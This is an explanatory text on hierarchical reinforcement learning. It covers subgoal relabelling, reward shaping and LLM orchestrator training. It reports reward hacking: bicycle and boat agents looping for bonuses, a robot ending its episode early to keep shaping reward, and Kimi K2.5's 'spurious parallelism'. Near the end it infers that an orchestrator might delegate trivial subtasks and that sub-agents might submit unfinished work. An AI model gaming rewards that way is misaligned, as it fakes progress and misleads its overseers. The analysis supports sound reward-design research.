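The cosine is 1 for movement exactly in the goal's direction, 0 for movement at right angles to it and −1 for movement in the opposite direction. In the experiments, c was 10. The Manager produces a new goal at every step and the Worker acts on the sum of the last few goals, so each goal gradually replaces the one before.

If the return over a stretch of play was better than expected, the Manager's update turns the goal towards the direction in which s actually changed over the next c steps. If the return was worse, the update turns the goal away from that direction.

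Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a Worker can more reliably shift the state in a given direction than reach an arbitrary point. A direction has no endpoint, so it can't be too far away, and the Worker can't stop early by claiming to have arrived. But the cosine ignores distance, so the Worker earns as much intrinsic reward for moving slowly in the right direction as for moving quickly. The Worker also receives the task's reward, a departure from Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding that may discourage slow movement.

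Removing the task's reward from the Worker lowered performance, though this version still did better than the other alternatives tested. One of those used absolute destinations instead of directions and did significantly worse than the full system. Cutting the Manager's horizon from ten steps to one also lowered performance, but less than most of the other changes. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the full system solved the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a single-level agent with a similar number of parameters needed over 300 million. These results average the best five of 100 runs with randomly drawn settings, so they reflect well-tuned rather than typical performance.

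### A fixed clock and rewritten goals

HIRO's upper level asks for a change in the agent's position, such as 5 units forward, and asks again every c steps. The lower level's reward on each step is minus the remaining distance:

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

As the agent moves, the program subtracts the movement from g, so the goal stays at the same place in the world.

The upper level learns from stored experience, which is difficult because the lower level changes as it learns. In an old record, the upper level ordered the ant to move 10 units and the ant got an apple, but the current lower level would respond to that order differently. HIRO therefore replaces the old goal with one that would make the current lower level likely to repeat the old actions. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change. For each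 one, it calculates the actions that the current lower level would take, and it keeps the candidate whose actions are closest to those in the record. If the current lower level would respond to "3 units forward" with the ant's old, feeble steps, HIRO changes the recorded goal from 10 units to 3 and keeps the apple as the result.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this relabelling as HIRO's solution to subgoals that the lower level can't reach. It solves the problem only partly, because it keeps the records consistent with the lower level's current behaviour but doesn't penalise missed subgoals. The upper level may therefore keep setting unreachable subgoals if attempting them earns reward.

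HIRO's designers compared versions of the system on four ant tasks. Without relabelling, the agents often did quite well, but relabelling helped significantly on the two hardest tasks, in which the ant has to push a block out of its way or into a chasm. Another version trained the lower level for 2 million steps and then froze it, so that its response to a given goal could no longer change. This version did better than HIRO on Ant Gather, where similar movements suffice throughout, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages. An agent with only one level made almost no progress.

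HIRO's designers also built the main ideas of FeUdal Networks into their own program, though they had to reconstruct the earlier system without its official code. With the cosine reward, the success rate was 16 per cent in a maze, against 99 per cent for HIRO, and 6 and 7 per cent on the two block tasks, against 92 and 66 per cent. These results seem to conflict with the finding by Vezhnevets and colleagues that directions work better than destinations. However, Vezhnevets and colleagues used a learned summary of a game screen, in which an absolute destination may be hard to reach, whereas HIRO's goals are physical positions. Together, the results suggest that the best kind of goal depends on how the system represents states.

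### Testing whether a subgoal is reachable

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which also returns control to the upper level when the lower level reaches its subgoal, but limits the lower level to H attempts. Each level receives a reward of -1 for every attempt that doesn't reach its goal and 0 for the attempt that does. Since no reward is positive, neither level can raise its score by reaching the same subgoal repeatedly.

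When the lower level misses its goal, HAC replaces that goal in the training record with the state the lower level actually reached. For example, if the upper level sets state A as the goal and the agent ends up in state B after five moves, HAC records B as the goal. The upper level thus learns as if the lower level were already perfect, so what it learns stays valid while the lower level improves. HIRO instead changes the recorded goal to match what the lower level can do now.

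Because HAC rewrites every miss, the upper level's records contain only subgoals that the robot reached within H moves. They include no evidence that distant subgoals are bad, so the upper level's neural network may assign them high values by accident. HAC therefore tests some subgoals, 30 per cent of them in the experiments. During a test, the lower level follows its policy without the random variation it normally adds for exploration. If it misses the subgoal, the upper level receives a reward of −H, and no later reward counts towards that choice. With H = 5, a failed test scores −5, while a route of four reachable subgoals that ends at the goal scores −3, so the upper level learns to prefer the reachable route.

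When Levy and colleagues removed the subgoal tests from HAC, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in H moves, and gave those subgoals high values. Performance was significantly worse than with full HAC. It was also worse when the program penalised every missed subgoal, including those missed because of the lower level's random exploration. Levy and colleagues suggest that this penalty made the upper level choose subgoals that were too close, because nearby subgoals are less likely to be missed when the lower level acts partly at random. The upper level then has to set more subgoals in sequence, and control passes between the levels more often.

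Levy and colleagues set the thresholds for reaching a goal by hand. If a test doesn't include speed, a robot that enters the permitted region at the wrong speed passes when it shouldn't.

Levy and colleagues compared two-level HAC with HIRO on three simulated control tasks, and HAC did significantly better on all of them. They compared complete systems and used sparse rewards, which suit HAC, so their result doesn't show which relabelling rule is better in general. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) tested both relabelling rules in an ant maze, averaging at least five runs of each. HIRO's rule did better than HAC's, and both did better than no relabelling.

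Unreachable subgoals remain a problem in recent work. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) reports that hindsight relabelling often fails to correct them. Its system uses failed and partly successful attempts to map the limits of what the lower level can reach, and penalises routes through unreliable subgoals when it plans. *S3* (2026) keeps HIRO's fixed interval between subgoals and aims to choose subgoals whose results over one interval are less uncertain. It calls the state at the end of the interval the "landing state", which may differ from the state the upper level set as the subgoal.

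### Clock or arrival

| System | Lower level's reward | When the goal changes | What the upper level learns from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal learning | reward for obeying | when the agent crosses a border on the manager's map | nothing directly |
| FeUdal Networks | matching a direction, plus the task's reward | gradually, at every step | whether the direction actually taken was good |
| HIRO | minus the distance to the goal | every c steps | the result, under a goal that fits the current lower level |
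| HAC | −1 per attempt until arrival | on arrival or after H attempts | the result, as if it had ordered it, plus a penalty in some tests |

With a fixed clock, neither a loose test nor stalling can change the time of the handover, but the handover also happens regardless of progress. If c is 10, an agent that reaches its subgoal in 4 steps waits there for the other 6, and an agent whose subgoal is 14 steps away is still 4 steps short at the handover. This may not matter for a walking robot, because the upper level can set the remaining distance as the next subgoal. It matters more if the lower level is halfway through a jump or has just begun to grip something.

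A time limit could also encourage the lower level to lunge at the last moment, like the Hopper agents that threw themselves forward as the episode ended. HIRO avoids this because the records that train its lower level always carry the old goal forward, even when the upper level is about to replace it. The lower level therefore learns as if the goal would stay in force, which gives it a reason to reach the goal and remain there. Similarly, HAC cuts off the lower level's later rewards only when that level reaches the goal, not when its attempts run out.

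A short interval reduces the waiting, but it may leave the lower level too little time to use a goal. In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) varied the interval in a neural network that solves visual puzzles. In this network, a slow module sets a direction for the internal state of a fast one. The training loss, where lower is better, was 1.674 with a new direction at every step, 1.640 with no directions and 1.544 with a new direction every three steps. It stayed below 1.6 for intervals of three to eight steps, so Chadha concludes that stale goals do less harm than constantly changing ones. The evidence is weak, because five repeats at three steps averaged 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the gap between changing the direction at every step and having none is smaller than this variation between runs. The network also never acted in an environment.

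Liu and Jing found a case where changing subgoals constantly helps. They trained HAC agents in the usual way but let them choose a new subgoal at every step during testing. In a randomised ant task, success rose from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent. In three other tasks it rose by 2 to 3 points, though in one of these, a maze of four rooms, the gain was well within the spread between seeds. An agent that can change its subgoal at any time doesn't have to wait out a bad one, and a false arrival no longer determines when the upper level chooses the next.

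Changing subgoals freely during training is riskier, because it can interrupt a subtask before the lower level's reward is settled and give the actions that follow to a different subtask. In two versions of the four-room grid, option-critic agents that chose an option again at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that had committed to their options while learning.

An upper level also has to learn for the kind of handover it will use. In a small grid world, Liu and Jing calculated the expected number of steps to the goal:

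| Upper level trained to | Keeps each subtask to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| keep each subtask to its end | 12 | 11 |
| choose again at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first agent choose again saves one step, and training it to do so saves three more. But the agent trained to choose again does worst of all if a designer then makes it finish every subtask.

Liu and Jing proved that in a two-level hierarchy, having the upper level choose again at every step is at least as good as any other schedule, provided that its policy was optimal for the schedule it trained under and the lower level stays fixed. The guarantee can fail with more levels, because a middle level may pursue a different reward from the top level's, and letting it choose more often can then make the overall result worse.

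## Bonuses for passing from one stage to the next

An upper level that can change its subgoal at every step can also complete many subgoals, which becomes a problem if the designer gives a bonus for each one. But these bonuses are useful when the main reward is hard to reach. Suppose a robot has to take a part from a shelf and fit it to a machine, and the only reward is 10 points for fitting it. A robot that moves at random may never fit the part, and until it does, every attempt scores the same. A bonus for picking up the part gives the robot something to learn from much sooner.

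Let the whole job take 20 steps, with the pick-up on the first, and let γ be 0.99. The 10 points are then worth 8.26 at the start, so with a bonus of 1 for the pick-up, finishing the job is worth 9.26. But the robot can also put the part back on the shelf and pick it up again. Each lap takes two steps and pays 1 point, and an endless series of laps is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

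The robot gets the highest return by never fitting the part. With these numbers, looping is worse than fitting the part only if the bonus is below about 0.17, or below about 0.02 at γ = 0.999. A bonus that small may not guide the robot much.

### The bicycle that went round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward function favoured this behaviour and that circles of a certain size are physically very stable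 on a bicycle.

Klassen's (2016) seminar slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a row of states with a goal at one end. Each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. An agent therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this enough times it can collect more than any reward for reaching the goal.

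Other designers have made the same mistake. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing agent that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so going in circles earned more than finishing the race. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn that a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball may earn more by touching the ball than by scoring.

### Paying for the change in a score

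A designer can close the loop by charging the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how large the charge has to be. The designer attaches a score Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state, and adds this to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the robot's potential is 0 while its gripper is empty and 1 while it holds the part, picking up the part gives a bonus of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Putting it back one step later gives −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the total is exactly zero. Holding the part forever also gains nothing, because each step of holding loses 0.01 and the discounted losses add up to the 0.99 received for the pick-up.

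The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, picking up gives a reward of 1, and putting back gives a penalty of 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.99. The robot then gains 0.01 on every lap.

To see why the method works in general, add up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps. Every state in the middle of the run contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, at the same discount. These terms cancel and leave

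γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same is true from any later state s, where shaping lowers each Q(s, a) by Φ(s). For example, in a state with a potential of 1, two actions with values of 5.0 and 5.2 would now have values of 4.0 and 4.2. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

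Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

What shaping can change is how quickly the agent learns. The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, because the agent could then identify the best action from the next reward alone. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need the agent to learn, but a rough estimate may still help. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues used in a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal:

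Φ(s) = −(5 − n − 0.5) t / 5

Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of how many steps the trip takes. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag, so this is a stage bonus written as a potential.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values include the potentials. Shaping is therefore like an initial guess about which states are good. A bad guess doesn't change which policy is best, but the agent may take a long time to correct it.

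### The potential of the last state

If the run does end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the sum, and the agent's choices affect it. Suppose the designer sets the potential for holding the part at 10 instead of 1, and the robot can switch itself off, which ends the episode. The robot picks up the part, which adds 9.9, and switches off while still holding it. The last state has a potential of 10, like the one before it, so the final step subtracts only 0.1, and the total is 9.80. If the robot fits the part instead, the gripper ends up empty, with a potential of 0, and the total is still 8.26, so the robot does better by switching off before it finishes the task.

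*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example with two exits. The first has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve this, because the same difference in potential could occur one step earlier.

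Grześ's solution is to give whichever state the run ends in a potential of 0. The robot that switches off while holding the part then loses 10 on its final step, so its total is 0. Without discounting, the rule doesn't favour giving up, even when potentials are negative. An agent that gives up before collecting any flags would receive 45 points for doing so, but every run that ends has a shaping total of 45, including those that reach the goal.

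Grześ treats a time-out like any other ending and requires the potential there to be 0 too. This is right if the training program counts no value after the time-out. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the estimated value of the next state when the time limit is only a convenience. The sum of rewards then continues past the time-out, and it follows from the algebra that the state should keep its ordinary potential.

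### Shaping over whole options

An upper level that chooses options sees only the state where an option starts and the state where it stops, which may be many steps apart. If we apply Grześ's sum to the k steps of one option instead of a whole episode, the shaping reward for the upper level is

F = γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose one option takes 10 steps to fetch the part and another puts it back, with potentials of 0 and 1 again. The bonus for fetching is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. The penalty for putting the part back is 1, but it comes ten steps after the first choice, so it is discounted to 0.904 and cancels the bonus. Under the one-step formula, the bonus for fetching would be 0.99, and the agent would gain 0.086 per lap. The gain would be larger if fetching took longer.

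The derivation also shows that potential-based shaping can't stop learned options from shrinking to single steps. Shaping lowers the value of continuing, Q(s′, o), and the value of choosing again, V(s′), by the same Φ(s′). The update for the termination probability β depends on the difference between these values, which doesn't change. A deliberation cost does affect β, because it isn't a potential.

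A subtask whose score stops at its exit is different, because the exit acts as an ending. Shaping has no effect on which exit is best if the potential there is 0, but it favours some exits over others if they keep their potentials, which a designer may want. In the two-door example, the robot wrongly prefers the left door, which scores −3, to the right, which scores −5. Setting the potentials at the doors to the reward still to come, −10 and −2, changes the scores to −13 and −7, ignoring a constant that is the same for both, so the robot prefers the right door. Keeping these potentials breaks Grześ's rule but has the same effect as a pseudo-reward, and the designer needs the same knowledge to set them correctly.

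### Keeping a record of the stages

A designer can also make each bonus available only once. The robot's position and grip don't show whether it has picked up the part before, so the reward function needs a memory. *Reward Machines* (2020) presents a reward function with such a memory, called a *reward machine*, and several learning methods that use it. A reward machine is a diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow has a condition, such as "the robot has picked up the part", and a reward. When an event satisfies the condition on an arrow out of the current stage, the machine moves along the arrow and gives the reward. Otherwise it stays in the same stage. After the first pick-up, the machine is in a stage such as "part fetched", and no arrow from there gives a reward for a second pick-up. The agent learns from the machine's stage as well as the state of the environment, so the reward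 again depends only on information the agent has.

This protection depends on how the designer draws the diagram. If the designer adds an arrow back to the first stage for when the part returns to the shelf, the robot can earn the bonus repeatedly. Without that arrow, the machine still records the part as fetched after the robot has put it back. Even a bonus earned only once can change the best policy. If fetching an optional tool earns the robot a bonus of 1 and lowers its other rewards by 0.5, the robot will fetch the tool even though it doesn't need it.

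*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to combine the two approaches, in which a program treats the machine itself as a small decision problem, calculates the value of each stage, and uses those values as potentials. In a machine with three arrows in a row, a reward of 1 on the last, and γ = 0.9, the stages have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the finished stage has 0. Moving from the first stage to the second earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while staying in the first loses 0.081. The agent therefore loses a little for every step of delay, and gets no bonus for progress that it could collect repeatedly.

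*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) lets one reward machine call another, like a subroutine. In its grid world, making a book requires paper and leather, in either order, and then one more stop. The machine for the book calls one machine for the paper and another for the leather. Each call becomes an option that ends when the called machine finishes. An option can also end because of an event other than its goal. For example, if the agent is on its way to start making paper and comes across the first ingredient for leather, the system switches to the leather machine.

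In the worst case, a single machine needs exponentially more stages than a hierarchy that does the same job. The hierarchy is also easier to learn from experience. For one task with two levels, the system of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues took 1.5 seconds on average to learn the hierarchy and 3.2 seconds to learn a single machine. Three other methods took between 17 and 348 seconds to learn the single machine. In the hardest grid, an agent that explored with single moves needed 128 times as many episodes to find its first successful runs of that task as one that explored with learned options.

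But the lowest-level options receive a reward of 1 for satisfying their condition and nothing afterwards, so the resulting policy is only recursively optimal, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues acknowledge.

### Steering an agent away from a loop

All these methods change the reward. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the agent's early training. One of its test games is Kangaroo, in which the player has to climb ladders to reach a joey but can also earn points by punching enemies. Agents trained with PPO, a standard non-hierarchical algorithm, stay in a corner and punch.

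Ye and colleagues' system, H²RL, starts with a set of options such as "ascend" and "deal with enemies". Each is a separate network trained in a modified version of the game with its own reward. A logic program chooses among the options at every step, so the program, rather than the option, determines when an option stops. It chooses using rules about the objects on the screen. In Donkey Kong, for example, the rules are to climb if nothing is near, use the hammer if there is one on the level, and jump if a barrel is close. During pretraining, a gate mixes the actions proposed by the logic program with those of an ordinary neural network, which is trained at the same time. Ye and colleagues then discard the logic program and the options, and train the neural network further on the ordinary game.

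| Agent | Seaquest | Kangaroo | Kangaroo runs reaching floor 3 | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,247 | 14,592 | 0% | 4,536 |
| PPO with object data | 1,848 | 14,247 | 0% | 4,268 |
| Options with a neural manager | 1,906 | 10,601 | 0% | 418 |
| Options with the logic program | 1,281 | 2,238 | 30% | 905 |
| H²RL, network and logic together | 2,812 | 5,351 | 60% | 33,657 |
| H²RL, network after further training | 4,759 | 131,842 | not reported | 216,793 |

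In Kangaroo, PPO never reached the second floor, yet it scored almost three times as much as the mixed H²RL agent, which reached that floor in every run. A designer who compared only these two scores would have kept the worse agent. The neural manager had the same kind of hierarchy and also stayed in the corner, so neither having options nor the extra information about objects was enough to get an agent out of it.

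Ye and colleagues didn't report how often the further-trained network climbed, but its score is hard to explain otherwise. Two other algorithms, DQN and C51, also never reached the second floor on their own. After pretraining with H²RL, both reached the top floor in every run, and DQN's score rose from 14,822 to 114,665.

The gains were uneven, and pretraining brought no clear benefit in Seaquest, which Ye and colleagues suggest may be due to poor rules or options. The Donkey Kong score has a standard deviation of 125,655. Experts also supplied the options' rewards and the modified games, so part of the improvement comes from their knowledge. For instance, the "ascend" option learned from a bonus of 20 for reaching certain positions, which is a stage bonus. Ye and colleagues warn that bad rules could teach an agent flawed behavior that is hard to correct with later training.

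### When the original reward is wrong

The Kangaroo loop of punching in the corner was a poor policy by the game's own points, since the further-trained network earned nine times as much. PPO had settled on it without finding anything better, and a better start was enough to get past it. The bicycle agent, by contrast, had no higher-earning policy to find if circling really did earn the most reward. Pretraining might keep such an agent on course for a while, but further training on the same reward would tend to bring the circles back.

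Potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong reward either. It always preserves the set of optimal policies, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes. A policy that is optimal under a wrong reward must therefore stay optimal after shaping. In the earlier 15-step task with a constant of −1 per step, quitting was worth 0 and finishing −5.3. If the starting state has a potential of −8 and every ending has a potential of 0, those returns become 8 and 2.7, and the agent still quits.

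This may be one reason why roboticists often do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on plain shaping rewards, and the studies that report faster learning with potentials mostly used grid worlds or other simple systems. A designer who adds a penalty for jerky movement wants the best policy to change, so the penalty can't take the potential form. The designer then has to check in some other way whether the agent can gain reward by looping or exiting early.

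## Language-model agents that delegate and decide when they are done

Many current systems arrange language models in a hierarchy, in which one model instance, the *orchestrator*, splits a long task among other instances, its *sub-agents*. Each sub-agent has its own conversation history, and the orchestrator sees only what the sub-agent sends back. Each sub-agent has to decide when its part is done, and the orchestrator when the whole task is done.

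### Delegate, submit, finish

In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the orchestrator only two actions. *Delegate* creates a sub-agent from an instruction, background information, a set of tools and a choice of model. *Finish* gives the final answer and ends the run. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) give each sub-agent tools, a budget of steps and a *Submit* action that ends its work and returns a result.

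A delegated subtask has most of the parts of an option. The sub-agent's model, working from the instruction, supplies the policy. The sub-agent's choice to submit serves as the termination function β, so the lower level controls the exit, and the step budget acts as a timeout. Submitting ends only the subtask, because the orchestrator carries on with the result, whereas finishing ends the episode. Only the start set is missing, since the orchestrator can delegate any job at any time.

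Feng and colleagues' system, PORCHESTRA, also lets a sub-agent hand back control without ending its subtask. A sub-agent that lacks a tool or finds its instruction unclear can pause and ask for a change, and the orchestrator then revises the job or stops it. When Feng and colleagues removed tools from sub-agents mid-task, the system recovered in 92 per cent of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. They also tried returning control to the orchestrator every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Shorter intervals improved recovery but used more resources, and on a benchmark of changing everyday tasks they could lower overall success by interrupting the sub-agents' work. HIRO's fixed interval has a similar drawback.

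These systems differ from agents that use options in two ways. An ordinary agent runs one option at a time, whereas an orchestrator may run dozens of sub-agents at once. More importantly, many of these systems were never trained as a hierarchy. AOrchestra works with off-the-shelf models without further training. In an optional version, Ruan and colleagues fine-tune the orchestrator to copy an expert's decisions, including the decision to finish. An orchestrator trained this way may stop at the wrong time because the expert did or because it copied the expert badly, but it has not learned to stop early by being rewarded for it.

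How commercial systems are trained is often unknown. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) notes that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explains how they run agents in parallel, but not whether the coordination was trained with reinforcement learning.

The models inside these systems have usually had some reinforcement learning, though often on single responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which each token is an action and the episode lasts until the model produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length. There is typically one reward, at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1. Extra steps therefore neither add nor subtract reward, so the termination and survival biases that come from a constant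 reward per step don't arise. Stopping early lowers the return only if more work would have improved the answer.

### Kimi's orchestrator reward

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that learned to delegate by reinforcement learning. Only the orchestrator learns, because its sub-agents are frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training. The learning program treats their replies as observations, like the results of a web search.

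The Kimi Team froze the sub-agents because the final outcome doesn't reliably show how well each one did. The answer can be correct despite a sub-agent's mistake, or wrong even though some sub-agents succeeded. Freezing them also keeps the options fixed, as the theory of semi-Markov decision processes requires, but only within a stage of training, because the team starts with small sub-agents and later replaces them with larger ones.

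The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the solution to the whole task. An orchestrator trained on this term alone can fall into *serial collapse*, in which it does everything itself. This is a local optimum because an orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may do better alone, and if it stops delegating, it never gets better at it. The term r_parallel therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.

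That bonus has the same weakness as a bonus for picking up a part. The orchestrator can collect it by launching many sub-agents without usefully dividing the task. The Kimi Team calls this *spurious parallelism* and describes it as reward hacking. The bonus r_finish is meant to prevent this by rewarding the share of sub-agents that complete their assigned subtasks. Neither bonus is potential-based, so both can change which policy is best. The team therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training.

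These values are invented to show how the terms interact. Suppose r_parallel is 0.1 for each sub-agent, up to ten, and both weights equal λ. The orchestrator solves 60 per cent of tasks alone and 70 per cent when it divides the work sensibly among four sub-agents.

| Orchestrator's policy | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Launches ten sub-agents that finish nothing | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
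| Divides the work among four sub-agents | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Launches ten sub-agents with trivial jobs | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The finish reward works as intended in the second row, where ten idle sub-agents score less than a sensible division at every weight. But ten sub-agents with trivial jobs, such as replying with a single word, all finish. With these numbers, assigning trivial jobs scores best unless λ is below about 0.17.

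### Counting only the slowest branch

The Kimi Team also limit how long a run can take, and they count its length in *critical steps*. They divide a run into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts and may launch a group of sub-agents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest of them:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent), summed over the stages

Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to launch three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and then one more step to write the answer. The first stage counts as 1 + 30 critical steps and the second as 1, for a total of 32, although the orchestrator and sub-agents took 54 steps altogether. If the orchestrator splits the longest job into two parallel jobs of 15 steps each, the number of critical steps falls to 17.

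Kimi's launch announcement notes that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the critical path. But they don't add to the total if they finish before the slowest sub-agent. In the example, five extra sub-agents that take 5 steps each would leave the total at 32. The limit on critical steps therefore encourages a balanced division of work but doesn't discourage padding, even once the bonuses are gone.

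### What a finish-rate reward could encourage

The most obvious way for an orchestrator to raise its finish rate is to delegate trivial subtasks. If it delegates three hard subtasks and one fails, its finish rate is 67 per cent. Adding seven trivial subtasks that succeed raises the rate to 90 per cent, but the failed subtask remains unsolved. The orchestrator could also avoid useful subtasks that are likely to fail. Searching an obscure archive might have a 30 per cent chance of finding a decisive document, but most such searches would fail and lower the finish rate.

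*Kimi K2.5* describes the term as a reward for successful completion, whereas Zhang describes it as a reward for all sub-agents "reaching termination". If termination were enough, a sub-agent that returned "nothing found" after one search would count as much as one that found the answer. If success were required, some program would have to judge it, and the orchestrator would have a reason to write instructions that are easy to satisfy.

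The frozen sub-agents can't learn to exploit the reward. If they were trained on it too, they would have an incentive to submit unfinished work, much as a robot's lower level can pass a loose test for its subgoal without reaching it. Because only the orchestrator learns, training changes what it delegates and how it words each task.

These are inferences from the formula, and the Kimi Team don't report that their orchestrator did any of this. The final weights of zero should also remove most of the incentive. But according to Zhang, an orchestrator may fall back into serial collapse as the bonuses shrink, and lowering them gradually reduces this risk. Zhang adds that the team hasn't disclosed its schedule for lowering them and that nobody has a theory of what it should be.

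Training produced an orchestrator that delegates, and accuracy rose along with the amount of parallel work. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the full system scored 78.4 per cent, against 60.6 per cent for the same model working alone. Part of this gain probably comes from giving each sub-agent a separate history, because a single agent that discarded its history whenever it grew too long scored 74.9 per cent. The system was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on broad searches. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the finish reward, so it isn't clear how common spurious parallelism was without it. Zhang also finds too little detail about the method and its ablations to reproduce the training.

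### Does anyone train the decision to finish?

Zhang's survey divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, which agent to give a job to, what to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. It covers 84 works, with a cut-off of 4 May 2026. Zhang found methods that train each of the first four decisions but no explicit reinforcement learning method for stopping. The systems surveyed stop when an outside check confirms the answer or when they reach a fixed number of steps. Zhang proposes adding a stop action and training it on the task reward minus a penalty for the steps taken.

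The word "explicit" matters because Kimi's learning rule adjusts the probability of every token the orchestrator produces, including the tokens that end a run. The reward can therefore change when the orchestrator stops, even though no term in the reward is about stopping. The same is true of the option-critic's β, which is trained on the return alone. Zhang's survey covers only a selected pool, so it doesn't rule out a method elsewhere.

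Ruan and colleagues define AOrchestra's objective as maximising success minus a weighted cost, which is close to what Zhang proposes. They have another model rewrite the orchestrator's instructions based on records of past runs, with their success and cost, rather than training the orchestrator's weights on this objective. This lowered the average cost on one benchmark by 18.5 per cent and slightly raised success. Most of the changes to the instructions concerned which models and tools to use.

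PORCHESTRA, from October 2026, trains the finish action. Feng and colleagues multiply the final reward by the log-probability of each decision, so a successful run makes all of its decisions more likely, including the decision to finish when it did. This is a coarse signal for timing. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the orchestrator has the answer after four rounds but finishes after twelve, the update still reinforces its decisions to continue. If it finishes too soon and fails, the run contributes nothing to the update, so the orchestrator learns nothing directly from the mistake.

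The method also uses a finer signal. When a sub-agent reports a problem, the model judges whether an earlier decision caused it and writes a suggested correction. The method then trains the orchestrator towards what it would have done with that advice. The finish action gets no such signal, because no sub-agent reports back after the run ends. With both signals, a small orchestrator's success rose from 72.4 to 77.9 per cent on the research benchmark GAIA and from 43.8 to 49.2 per cent on its successor, GAIA2. These scores don't show whether the orchestrator got better at choosing when to finish.

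### Teaching a single agent when it knows enough

Stopping is easier to train in isolation. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained single models to decide when to stop gathering information. In their medical task, one model questions a simulated patient, a second decides after each answer whether to continue or stop, and a third gives a diagnosis from the conversation. The model that decides when to stop therefore doesn't evaluate its own work, and the other two models stay fixed while it is trained.

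Liu and colleagues measured how often the diagnosis would be right after each answer. They labelled a point "terminate" if the answer raised this success rate by at least 50 per cent. For each one, they built a "continue" example by changing only the last question and answer so that the success rate stayed below 30 per cent. They then added a written explanation to each example and fine-tuned a small model on the result.

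The matched pairs keep a model from relying on the length of the conversation to decide when to stop. A model fine-tuned on ordinary examples stopped more often as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had revealed, while a model trained on the pairs stopped mostly where the success rate jumped. Liu and colleagues compared each model with a simple rule of always asking that model's average number of questions. CaRT led to clearly more correct diagnoses than this rule, while the untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned model did about as well as the rule. On dermatology cases unlike the training data, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the rule. CaRT also solved more problems with less text on a mathematics competition.

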